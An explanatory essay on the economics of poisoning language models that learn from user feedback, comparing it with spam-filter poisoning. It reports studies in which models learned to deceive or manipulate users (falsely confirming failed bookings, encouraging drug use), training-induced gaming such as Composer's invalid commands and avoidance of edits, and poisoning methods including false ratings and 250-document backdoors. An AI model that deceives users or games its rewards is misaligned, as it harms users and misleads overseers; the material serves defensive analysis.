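# Who would try to manipulate language models that learn from deployment, and why

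## How does a deployed language model learn from its users?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large collections of text, then release them as chat assistants and coding tools. Some companies also train later versions on how people used earlier ones, including the answers they rated, the conversations they had, and the suggested code they kept or deleted. This is called learning from deployment, and it lets anyone who uses the product supply a little of the data that shapes the next version. Supplying such data to change what the model learns, for one's own advantage, is called poisoning. A single prank is easy to imagine, but it is harder to say whether anyone would gain enough to keep a campaign going for months, as spammers have with email. The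 answer depends first on how users' behaviour gets into a model.

### Weights, retrieved pages and saved memory

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that set how strongly each part of its network influences the next. They begin as random values. Training repeatedly shows the model examples, measures how far its output is from what the developer wanted, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Everyone who uses a particular model gets answers computed from the same weights, so a change to them reaches every user and lasts until the developer trains the model again or goes back to an older copy.

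Most of the training goes into predicting ordinary text. Preference tuning comes afterwards and makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer people rated well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works for ChatGPT. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses, scores them with "reward signals", and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

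The update cycle is the time from collecting user data to releasing a model trained on it. Most models' weights do not change between releases. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early 2026 article in Transformer, points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job does not change them. The weights are kept fixed partly because training on new material tends to overwrite what the model learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Fixed weights also protect against manipulation, since the article notes that bad actors could easily make a model racist if it updated on every piece of feedback.

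An assistant can seem to learn even when its weights stay the same. Many assistants keep a saved memory, which is a set of notes about one user that the software stores in a separate database and feeds back to the model in later conversations. Many also use retrieval, looking up web pages or documents while answering. Suppose a mattress company wants a chatbot to praise its mattresses. A false review planted on a web page can affect anyone whose question brings up that page, but only while the search keeps finding it. A false note in a user's saved memory affects only that user. If the company could get its praise into the weights, the chatbot might recommend the mattress to everybody, with no page to cite or note to delete. Pages and memories are much easier to reach, which is a strong reason not to target the weights, but only a change to the weights could have a lasting effect on all users.

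### The routes from use to weights

The most obvious route is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which any user can press. OpenAI confirmed in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses these ratings to shape its models' behaviour. A rating has no effect until the next update. OpenAI counted five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in the year after its launch in May 2024, or one every two to three months. OpenAI also uses ratings to help decide whether to release a new model. It tries the candidate on a small number of users and compares their ratings with those for the existing model (an A/B test), but an outsider cannot choose to be in the test group.

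Models can also learn from users who never rate anything. Leaving a suggested edit in place in effect signals approval, while writing back to complain signals disapproval. Only users whose settings allow the company to train on their activity can influence the model this way. In the code editor Cursor, a single switch called "Privacy Mode" controls this. Cursor promises in its *Data Use & Privacy Overview* not to train on customers' data while the mode is on, and reserves the right to use their prompts, code and editor actions when it is off. A manipulator would leave it off, so the setting does not keep hostile data out. Careful companies will turn it on, which removes some of the honest data that would otherwise dilute the hostile data. This is the quickest of the routes, and Cursor has gone from users' reactions to a new set of weights in hours.

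Companies can also train on the conversations themselves. According to NeuronFeed, a technology news site, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) trained its Grok 4.5 model on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) of Cursor data. With this method, a user's text can't affect the model until the next version, which usually takes months. The text may never be included, since SpaceXAI said it had invested heavily in filtering and curating the data.

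The last route is through public web text, which developers collect for training. Anyone who can publish a page, or edit one that others own, may get text into a future model's training data without needing a user account. This route is probably the slowest, because the writer has to wait until a developer collects new data, trains on it and releases the result. BASENOR's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a post on a vendor's blog, puts the usual gap between major releases at six to twelve months, though this is a rough figure from a weak source. In the meantime, models that search the web can retrieve the page as soon as a search engine has found it, so the same text may influence answers through both retrieval and training.

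### Cursor's five-hour cycle

The most detailed account of rapid learning from users is *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor. It explains how the company trains Composer, its coding model, on live use through reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. Composer reads a programmer's files, runs commands and edits code. An online course from Daily Dose of Data Science dates the announcement to March 2026. Cursor had used the technique before on Tab, its autocomplete model.

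Each cycle begins in the editor, where Cursor records how people respond to the current version of Composer. The company gathers billions of tokens of these interactions and converts them into rewards, which it uses to update all the model's weights. It then runs the new version, or checkpoint, through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to check whether anything has become significantly worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and people's reactions to it become the data for the next cycle. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several new versions in a day.

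A company can train a coding model on simulated tasks, but Jackson and colleagues explain that people are harder to simulate than computers. Training on real users avoids errors in simulating them, but the data is noisy, so Cursor needs large batches to see any progress. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor published neither the size of the test nor its length, but they show that training on ordinary behaviour at this scale changes the model in ways users can notice.

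The same account gives two examples of training going wrong. Cursor at first threw out any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools. An invalid command could therefore never earn a bad score, and training made Composer more likely to issue one when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward penalised bad code but not a failure to write code. The share of responses containing edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop through its monitoring and changed the reward.

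Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a natural defence against such failures, since real people trying to get work done will not tolerate a model that cheats. This is a reasonable point about accidents, but it is much weaker against poisoning because it assumes that users want what they appear to want. A person who deliberately keeps bad edits sends false approval through the same feedback that is supposed to catch the problem. Composer's main protection against that person is the volume of feedback from other users, along with the tests before release. Because updates are fast, a manipulator would see results within a day, but a few more cycles of honest feedback could undo them, so the effort might have to be continuous. Cursor has also been exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations or kinds of work, where fewer people would supply the data and each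 would have more influence.

It is uncertain whether the five-hour cycle still runs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version, and on written hints inserted where the model went wrong. Neither it nor Cursor's post announcing that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company mentions real-time learning. Cursor kept its permission to train on users' data after the sale. A version of its policy dated 3 September 2026, archived by ConductAtlas, contains the same clause about prompts and editor actions.

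SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that it retains Cursor's agent harness, the software through which the model acts on a programmer's files. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, describes a rebuilt agent architecture, so it is hard to tell how much of the old system for collecting feedback remains. Cursor does not appear to have said publicly whether the feedback loop continues. The safest reading is that the company has shown it can run such a loop and still has the legal right to.

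### Ratings that moved a model with no attacker

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, though nobody had attacked it. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive acts. OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

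An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the developer scores each answer as (1 − *u*) × main signal + *u* × user ratings, where *u* is the weight given to ratings. A blunt, accurate answer beats a flattering one by 0.2 on the main signal and loses to it by 0.6 on user ratings. The flattering answer wins overall when 0.6*u* is greater than 0.2(1 − *u*), which happens once *u* passes one quarter. Below that point the blunt answer still wins, but slightly above it, training pushes the model towards flattery every time the choice comes up. OpenAI has not published its real formula or the weight that ratings had in it, so an outsider cannot calculate how many false ratings would change which answer wins.

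OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its automated test results looked fine, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in the A/B test liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the user data. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was obvious. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

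OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and named changes to memory and fresher data as possible contributors alongside the ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings mattered. Still, the episode shows that user feedback can help shift a model's behavior for everyone, and that the shift can pass a major developer's review. Judging by this episode, an attacker who made ChatGPT behave strangely with all its users could expect the change to be reversed within a week, but a narrow change that few people ever see might last longer.

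Some experimental evidence supports that worry. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the current model, trained it on the best-rated ones as good examples and the worst-rated ones as bad examples, and started again with the updated model. They did this for four kinds of conversation, including therapy-like chats and requests to book travel. When the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error, the trained model said that the booking had gone through. It also told a simulated chef recovering from heroin addiction that a small dose before an important evening was a great idea.

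When only 2% of the simulated users were open to this sort of manipulation, the model still learned to recognise them by cues in the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It often scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training did little, and using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped somewhat but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

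The researchers simulated the users and built in their vulnerability, so the 2% should not be read as the share of ratings an attacker would need. The result is in one respect discouraging for attackers, because the model applied what it learned from the vulnerable minority to that minority rather than to everyone. An attacker with a thousand fake accounts wants to change the answers other people get, but may find that the model has learned to please only users who resemble the fake accounts. Williams and colleagues list malicious feedback among the reasons real ratings may be unreliable, but they did not simulate an attacker with a goal, which experiments with deliberately poisoned ratings have done.

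### Which systems learn from users now

Composer is the clearest case of frequent weight updates from live use, though its present state is in doubt, as described above. Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, may be another. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026) reports that Elon Musk asked users for feedback in March 2026 and confirmed that upgrades were arriving weekly. The same blog had earlier taken the promise of weekly improvements to suggest that the model adapts to usage. That is a guess, because engineers could also produce weekly upgrades by reading complaints and fixing faults by hand, without training the model on user data.

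The evidence about ChatGPT comes from OpenAI itself, but it is old. In 2025, OpenAI trained on ratings and released updated models every few months. After the sycophancy episode, it said it would revise how it collects feedback and weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which suggests it meant to keep using feedback in some form. OpenAI did not say in either of its two accounts how much it would rely on ratings afterward, and the release schedule may have changed since.

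By Transformer's description of leading models in early 2026, the weights of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini stay fixed after release. Claude's memory of earlier chats comes from a separate database. But developers can still use customers' data heavily to train the next release, which is the one a patient manipulator would target. It remains unclear how much of each new Claude, Gemini or Meta AI model comes from users' ratings and conversations with the last one, and how long that data takes to reach a new model.

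Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, a mid-2026 survey, counts more than 20 startups whose business depends on systems that improve with use. The first methods to arrive are mostly saved memory and revised instructions, which are easy to inspect and undo. Routine weight updates are coming more slowly, and the survey lists poisoning among the problems developers should solve before adopting them. It predicts that weight updates will take hold first in high-volume, valuable work with clear feedback. Programming fits that description well, since code either passes its tests or fails them.

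## What made email spam pay, and who attacked the filters?

Email spam offers some evidence about who gains enough from manipulation to keep doing it. Spammers have spent decades trying to get past filters that learn from users, and researchers have measured what some of them earned. Much of the effort went into disguising messages, but some groups also tried to change what the filters learned, which is the nearest precedent for poisoning a language model.

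### When a spam campaign makes money

Spam is a kind of direct marketing, like unwanted catalogues in the post, and the same rule determines whether either makes money. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) states that a campaign is profitable when the conversion rate (the share of messages that lead to a sale) times the profit per sale is greater than the cost of sending one message.

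Sending advertisements by post costs at least $250 per thousand, and about 2% of recipients respond, so each response costs about $12. Kanich and colleagues quote a retail price for spam of just under $80 per million messages, which is over 3,000 times cheaper. At that price, a spammer can profit even if nearly everyone ignores the message. The profit depends on how many people buy, and nobody had published a reliable measurement of that.

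### Inside the Storm botnet

Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a working spam operation called Storm. It was a botnet, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely. Storm's master servers sent instructions through intermediate machines, called proxies, to the worker machines that sent the spam. The researchers ran eight proxies and changed the links in the instructions passing through them, so that the spam led people to harmless copies of the advertised websites. Their copy of an online pharmacy let visitors fill a shopping basket but showed an error when they tried to check out, and the researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale. The experiment added no spam, because Storm would have sent the same messages without them.

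Over 26 days in March and April 2008, the workers received instructions to send 347.6 million of these pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted roughly 82.7 million, and spam filters then caught many of those. People visited the site 10,522 times, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages. The attempted purchases totaled $2,731.88, or just under $100 each.

At the retail price, delivery would have cost up to about $28,000, ten times what the messages brought in. The advertiser would also have had to share the revenue with the pharmacy. If they split it evenly, the advertiser would have earned about $49 a sale and needed one sale per 610,000 messages to cover delivery. Storm's conversion rate was one-twentieth of that. An advertiser paying by the message could have broken even only if delivery cost no more than about $4 per million messages.

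Twenty-eight sales is a small sample. If the same campaign ran again, chance alone could easily put the number between 19 and 40, but even 40 sales would have brought in less than $4,000. The true income might be lower because some buyers' cards failed, or higher because some buyers ordered again. None of this is likely to close a twentyfold gap. The price of delivery is less certain because it comes from anecdotal reports.

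Anyone who rented delivery at that price would probably have lost money, but the pharmacy spam kept coming. Kanich and colleagues suggest that Storm's owners were sending it for themselves. They had already infected the machines, so another million messages cost them almost nothing. Some evidence supports this. The pharmacy spam went to virtually the same mix of addresses as the spam that spread Storm's own malware, which only the owners had a reason to send. Both also used addresses that Storm had collected from infected computers. The smaller campaigns on the network went to a different mix and didn't use the collected addresses, which suggests they came from paying customers.

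Spam looks much more profitable for the network's owner. The eight proxies handled only about 1.5% of the network, so the whole pharmacy campaign may have taken in around $7,000 a day. Kanich and colleagues estimate that a year of uninterrupted spam would have brought in about $3.5 million, or $1.75 million after the pharmacy took half. They guess that the main cost was the labour of two or three good programmers. Storm also sent spam that spread its malware, which could infect between 3,500 and 8,500 new computers a day and so helped replace machines the owners lost.

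"Spamalytics" concludes that spam was profitable only for groups that could run the whole operation themselves, and that margins may have been thin enough for new defences to hurt them. It strongly warns against using its conversion rates in any other context, so the rate of one sale in 12 million is not much use for other kinds of manipulation. The more useful finding is that the same campaign could lose money for someone who rented the machines and make money for someone who already had them.

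### A small trade with large costs

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers about $20 billion. They based the revenue estimate on work by computer scientists who, like Kanich and colleagues, had infiltrated and monitored spam operations. The cost estimate combined the time people lost to unwanted mail with the money companies spent on filtering and servers to handle it. Society lost about $100 for each dollar spammers and merchants took in, and the ratio would be higher if the cost included other countries.

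Leaked business records provide a rough check on the revenue. In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues analysed the books of three Russian-based programmes that sold medicines online without prescriptions. Each side's records leaked after a feud between the owners turned to hacking. SpamIt, whose advertisers mostly used email, took $92 million in just under three years, or about $32 million a year. GlavMed took about $24 million a year and RX-Promotion about $10 million. The researchers had earlier found that more than a third of all spam advertised these programmes. If the rest of the spam earned as much per message, the whole trade would have taken in at most about $200 million a year. Leaving out GlavMed, whose advertisers mainly manipulated search results, lowers that to about $120 million. This crude calculation ignores spam that stole passwords instead of selling things,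 but it supports the order of magnitude of Rao and Reiley's estimate.

The ratio matters for language models because it separates the attacker's gain from everyone else's loss. A poisoning campaign could bring in very little money and still be worthwhile for whoever kept it, while the developer and the model's other users lost far more.

### Merchants, advertisers and botnet operators

The leaked records also show how spammers divided the work. Merchants ran the websites, took payments, shipped the drugs and dealt with customers. They depended on banks that would process card payments, a weakness that opponents of spam later exploited. Independent advertisers, called affiliates, brought in customers for a commission of 30–40% on each sale. According to McCoy and colleagues, this arrangement suited both sides. Affiliates could concentrate on attracting visitors and could switch to another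 merchant if one shut down. Merchants avoided some of the criminal risk of running a botnet. They also did not need to know which kind of advertising would work, because hundreds of affiliates tried their own methods and merchants paid only for those that produced sales.

The income was very uneven. SpamIt's 484 affiliates generated an average of about $190,000 each in sales over the whole period, which earned them perhaps $60,000 to $75,000 in commission. A few individuals across the three programmes generated more than $10 million each. The affiliates included the operators of many of the best-known botnets, including Storm. This fits Kanich and colleagues' view that Storm's owners were advertising for themselves, though as affiliates they did not need to run the pharmacy too.

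Other botnet operators rented out their machines. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues studied 16 servers belonging to Cutwail, a botnet that sent an estimated 46.5% of the world's spam at its peak in May 2009. Its clients got a web interface for designing campaigns, an instruction manual and a support team. One client rented at least eight of the separate spam operations the researchers found on the servers. Most clients were not selling pills. The most common use was phishing, which tricks people into handing over passwords, and one client advertised only Russian property. A stolen bank login can be worth far more than a commission on a packet of pills, which may be why these clients could afford to rent when a pharmacy advertiser might not have.

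### Evading a filter and poisoning it

A spammer can get past a filter by changing the message or by changing the filter. Changing the message is called evasion. Storm and Cutwail both generated slightly different text for each recipient, so a filter could not simply block copies. Cutwail's operators also ran their own copy of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, and a client could keep rewriting a message until it passed. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only one of several attached parts of an email, and hid the names of reputable websites in a part nobody would see.

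Evasion appeals to spammers because it needs no accounts at the email provider, lets them test messages in private before sending them, and benefits each spammer's own mail. Poisoning is worth the effort only if it offers them more. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley observed that most existing attacks on filters that read a message's content used evasion, and they set out to test what poisoning could do.

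Researchers attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the most telling words in a new message. It has to be retrained periodically because both kinds of mail change. The researchers added messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words to the training data and correctly labelled them as spam. SpamBayes then treated ordinary words as signs of spam. When these messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would get no benefit from keeping the filter on, and people who switch it off see all the spam.

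The figure of 1% understates the attack, because the messages were enormous. At 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail together. Their size also made them easy to catch. In a small trial, Nelson and colleagues tested how much each message would harm the filter before letting it into the training data. This test identified every attack message without flagging any ordinary spam.

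It is also hard to see why a spammer would pay for this attack, since breaking an organisation's filter lets in everybody's spam, including that of competitors who contributed nothing. An attacker has much more reason to seek a benefit that others cannot share without paying. The same researchers tested an attack of that type, in which a contractor sends spam containing words expected in a rival's bid, so that the filter hides the bid from the customer. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. The defence that had caught the broad attack did not work here, because the attack harmed a message that had not yet arrived. However, these were laboratory experiments, and the poisoning that spammers are known to have tried was simpler.

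### Spammers who voted for their own mail

Webmail users can move a message out of the junk folder by marking it "not spam", and many filters learn from those votes. In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen, a spammer from Connecticut, alleging that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as "not spam" (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*).

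Online Media Daily's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reports the complaint's allegation that the defendants moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. Doing this by hand, at five seconds a message, would take about 35 people working eight hours a day. An associate of Mizhen's then allegedly contacted Microsoft and cited the statistics as proof that recipients wanted the mail, and Microsoft unblocked it. If the complaint is right, the false votes misled Microsoft's staff as well as distorting its filter. Mizhen had already agreed to pay Microsoft $2 million to settle an earlier spam case, so Mizhen was an established spammer with money at stake. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) took the case as a warning to anyone developing a filter that learns from its users.

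Spammers also used bots, rather than hired people, to vote "not spam" from accounts they had broken into. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) found this in four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Its detection method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. Spammers were already using stolen accounts to send mail, so voting was another use for those accounts.

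The gain was exclusive to the spammer who cast the false votes. Providers block internet addresses that send a lot of spam, and Ramachandran and colleagues explain that false votes let a spammer's own addresses keep sending for longer. Stone-Gross and colleagues found in Cutwail's records that nearly half of its machines were on at least one public blacklist within three hours of coming online, and three quarters within six. The webmail provider kept its own blacklist, but if it blocked machines nearly as quickly, a few more hours before being blocked could have greatly increased the amount of spam each machine delivered.

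The attacks continued for years. Bursztein, who worked on protecting Google's services from abuse, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein gave no figures for how far any of them moved the filter, so the attempts show that these groups thought the attack was worth trying, but not that it paid. Gmail combined several different classifiers with a record of each sender's reputation, so a group that skewed one part might still have failed to get its mail delivered.

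Bursztein recommended limiting how much any one user can contribute to the training data and comparing each new filter with the old one on the same traffic. With the limit, a group trying to poison the filter needs more accounts to cast the same number of effective votes. A developer should also keep a fixed set of known spam and legitimate mail that every new version has to classify correctly. Bursztein also described people using the same reporting buttons to make false reports against competitors.

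### Why so few groups did it

The records don't show how many groups poisoned filters. Bursztein attributed the Gmail attacks to some of the most advanced spammers, and Microsoft's case concerned one man and his associates. One group can control a very large number of stolen accounts, so the 1.1 million accounts don't necessarily mean that many groups took part. Poisoning was probably a specialty of a few large operations, while evasion was so routine that Cutwail's operators built it into the software they rented out.

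Those operations had an advantage similar to that of Storm's owners. A newcomer would have had to buy or steal enough accounts to have any effect against the votes of honest users, and might have got nothing for it. A large group could use the accounts and machines it already had for sending spam, and go back to sending spam if the votes did not work. Bursztein notes that criminals routinely traded accounts and internet addresses on black-market forums, so a newcomer with enough money could still have bought the means, but would have needed a larger return to cover the purchase.

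Spammers could also quickly see whether their efforts were working. Cutwail's machines reported each successful or failed delivery to the server that controlled them, and checked whether they had been blacklisted. Mail servers accepted only about 30% of the messages, and even an accepted message might not reach the inbox. A spammer could check where messages ended up by opening a few accounts with the provider and sending test messages to them, which is how Kanich and colleagues measured filtering at Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail. A group that saw no improvement could stop before wasting much money.

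### Where language models differ

A spam filter decides whether each message is spam, and every spammer wants it to mistake spam for legitimate mail. False votes from separate groups can therefore add up, even when the groups are competing for the same customers. A language model answers questions on almost any subject, and the people who might try to manipulate it have different goals. Two rival mattress companies would each want the model to recommend their own mattresses, while a government may care only about how it describes a border dispute. These campaigns would not help each other, and some would cancel out, so each would have to justify its full cost by its own results.

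They could still share suppliers. Cutwail rented the same machines to phishers and to an estate agent, and a business selling fake accounts for rating chatbot answers could likewise serve customers who wanted the chatbot to say different things. Sharing suppliers might lower the cost for newcomers, but a supplier with a few large customers would also be easier for a developer to detect, because the same accounts would keep turning up.

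A language model could be an easier target than Gmail in some respects, because the variety of its answers makes defence harder. An email provider can check that a new filter still catches known examples of spam, but a developer cannot check a new model's answer to every question. A slight preference for one brand of mattress would be much harder to notice than the sycophancy that OpenAI's tests missed. An obscure subject may also get few honest ratings to outweigh the false ones.

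The attacker would have much more trouble than a spammer measuring the result. An email lands in either the inbox or the junk folder, but a model's recommendations vary with the wording of the question and from one attempt to the next. Even with an update cycle as short as Cursor's, the attacker could not easily tell whether the false data had changed anything, and most cycles are far longer.

The drug merchants paid affiliates by commission, crediting an affiliate with a sale when the customer had clicked on that affiliate's link. It would be difficult to pay people this way for poisoning a chatbot with false ratings. A customer who buys a mattress because a chatbot praised it may go straight to the shop, and nobody can then tell whose false ratings, if anyone's, produced the sale. A company might have to pay for poisoning in advance and accept most of the risk of failure, which the drug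 merchants could pass on to their affiliates.

A spammer can also spend in stages, sending a million messages and counting the sales before deciding whether to send another million. Someone poisoning a model has to pay for the whole campaign before the next version comes out, and a campaign that is too small may achieve nothing. If it succeeds, further recommendations cost the attacker nothing until the developer corrects or replaces the model. The payoff condition for spam compares the profit and cost of a single message, but the one for a language model has to weigh the cost of the whole campaign against a return that depends on the chance of success and how long the change lasts.

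## What would it cost to shift a model's weights?

A poisoning campaign's chance of success can be roughly estimated from experiments on small and medium-sized models, and its cost from the prices of fake accounts.

### The payoff condition

A poisoning campaign earns more than it costs when

*p* × *q* × *N* × *s* × *m* × *D* > *C* + *E*

The left side is the expected return. Suppose the mattress company wants a chatbot to recommend its mattress. Each month, people ask the chatbot *N* questions that it could answer with that recommendation. Poisoning raises the share of answers that include it by *q*. A share *s* of the people who get a changed answer act on it, and each brings the company a profit of *m*. The change lasts *D* months before the developer removes it. The campaign works only if the poison survives the developer's filtering and training, which has probability *p*. On the right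 side, *C* is the cost of the campaign and *E* is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught times the resulting loss.

Every input in this example is an assumption. People ask a million relevant questions a month (*N* = 1,000,000), and the poisoning adds the recommendation to 5% of the answers (*q* = 0.05), or 50,000. One in a hundred of those answers leads to an extra mattress sale (*s* = 0.01), for a total of 500. At $40 profit each (*m* = $40), the company earns an extra $20,000 a month, or $60,000 if the change lasts three months (*D* = 3). With a one in five chance of success (*p* = 0.2), the expected return is $12,000.

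The company should therefore spend less than $12,000, and four times out of five it would get nothing back. An operation that runs many campaigns can average out those failures, but a small company trying it once cannot. The risk of a penalty might be enough to deter the company. Boris Mizhen, the spammer Microsoft accused of gaming Hotmail's filter, had agreed to pay $2 million in an earlier case. A 1% chance of a similar bill would cost the mattress company $20,000 on average.

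### Exclusive gain

The profit *m* includes only what the attacker keeps. A benefit is an exclusive gain if the attacker doesn't share it with others who paid nothing. Extra recommendations for one company's mattress are mostly exclusive. But if the company taught the chatbot to tell people to replace their mattresses every five years, every mattress maker would sell more. A company with a tenth of the market would get about a tenth of the extra sales, so a campaign worth $12,000 to the industry would be worth about $1,200 to the company that paid for it.

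Its competitors would collect the other $10,800 without paying anything. Each company would prefer to let another one pay, which economists call free riding, so probably nobody would pay. Spammers had the same reason not to break a filter for everyone. The mattress makers could agree to split the cost, but they would have to keep the agreement secret, and each additional participant might reveal it. A company that already had most of the market would have less reason to wait for others to pay.

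### What false ratings can teach a model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, later revised) studies an attacker with no more access than an ordinary user. The attacker chooses the question and rates the answer, but the model writes it. To teach the model something false, the attacker has to get it to produce the falsehood some of the time and then approve those answers.

The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The researchers tuned it on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. One attack promoted the claim that a "wag" is an African animal, though no such animal exists. The model picked this claim in 5% of multiple-choice tests before the attack and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker had worded the questions. Another attack favoured code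 that skips a security check when connecting to a website, and the tuned model wrote such code in 60% of its answers to open coding tasks.

The attack mostly failed when the model had to produce the false fact itself. Asked an open question about the wag or about invented financial news, the model answered from its earlier training, even when the attacker supplied 40% of 5,000 ratings. In a preliminary run where half of the 10,000 ratings were poisoned, the false claim appeared in 16% of open answers, but an attacker is unlikely to supply half of a major developer's ratings.

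The difference probably comes from how preference tuning works. Ratings make an answer more or less likely than the alternatives, so they have the most effect on answers the model already gives fairly often. Suppose tuning multiplies the odds of an answer by ten. Insecure code the model used to write one time in ten would then appear in just over half of its answers, but a claim it used to make one time in a million would still appear only about once in 100,000. This problem doesn't show up in a multiple-choice test, because the test supplies the claim. Hillel and colleagues similarly conclude that it is easier to shift a model towards something it has already learned than to override its knowledge with a new idea. It would probably be easier, then, to promote a well-known mattress brand that the chatbot already sometimes recommends than an unknown brand, which is more like the wag.

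The weights can hold the false fact. When the researchers put the false claims into the training data as approved answers to plain questions, the model chose them in 97% of multiple-choice tests and repeated them in 93% of open answers. An attacker who can write training examples is therefore much more dangerous than one who can only rate what the model writes.

Honest ratings gave little protection. In multiple-choice tests on the false financial news, the model picked the false answer 34% of the time with no poisoning and 73% of the time with 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ratings were mostly irrelevant to the false claim and so did not counteract it. If that is right, an attacker has to outweigh only the honest ratings on one subject, which may be few, and not the millions on everything else.

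The tuning method also made a large difference. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single answers. Under DPO, which learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, the false claim appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice tests and 5% of open answers. The paper calls the two sets of results comparable, but the DPO effect looks much weaker. An attacker will usually not know which method a developer uses, or how the developer processes the ratings before training.

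### Poisoned documents

An attacker who plants text on web pages controls the wording of the training example. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many such documents an attack needs. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Here the behaviour was writing gibberish.

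With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would require far more documents for large models. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an already trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

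These results are much weaker evidence about mattresses. A trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training text, so no clean documents counteract the poisoned ones, but many thousands of clean pages discuss mattresses. Customers don't type secret phrases into their questions, so a backdoor would leave *N* close to zero. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

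In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to the mattress company's. They asked how much of the text that strangers post in website comments ends up in training data. Of 181,857 sampled web pages, 3.4% had comments. The researchers inserted their own comments into saved copies of the pages and ran them through the filters of an open training dataset. About 72% of the comments remained after text was extracted from the pages, and 5.5% of those passed the later filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that a randomly chosen page would carry a planted comment into the training data. They estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into the training data.

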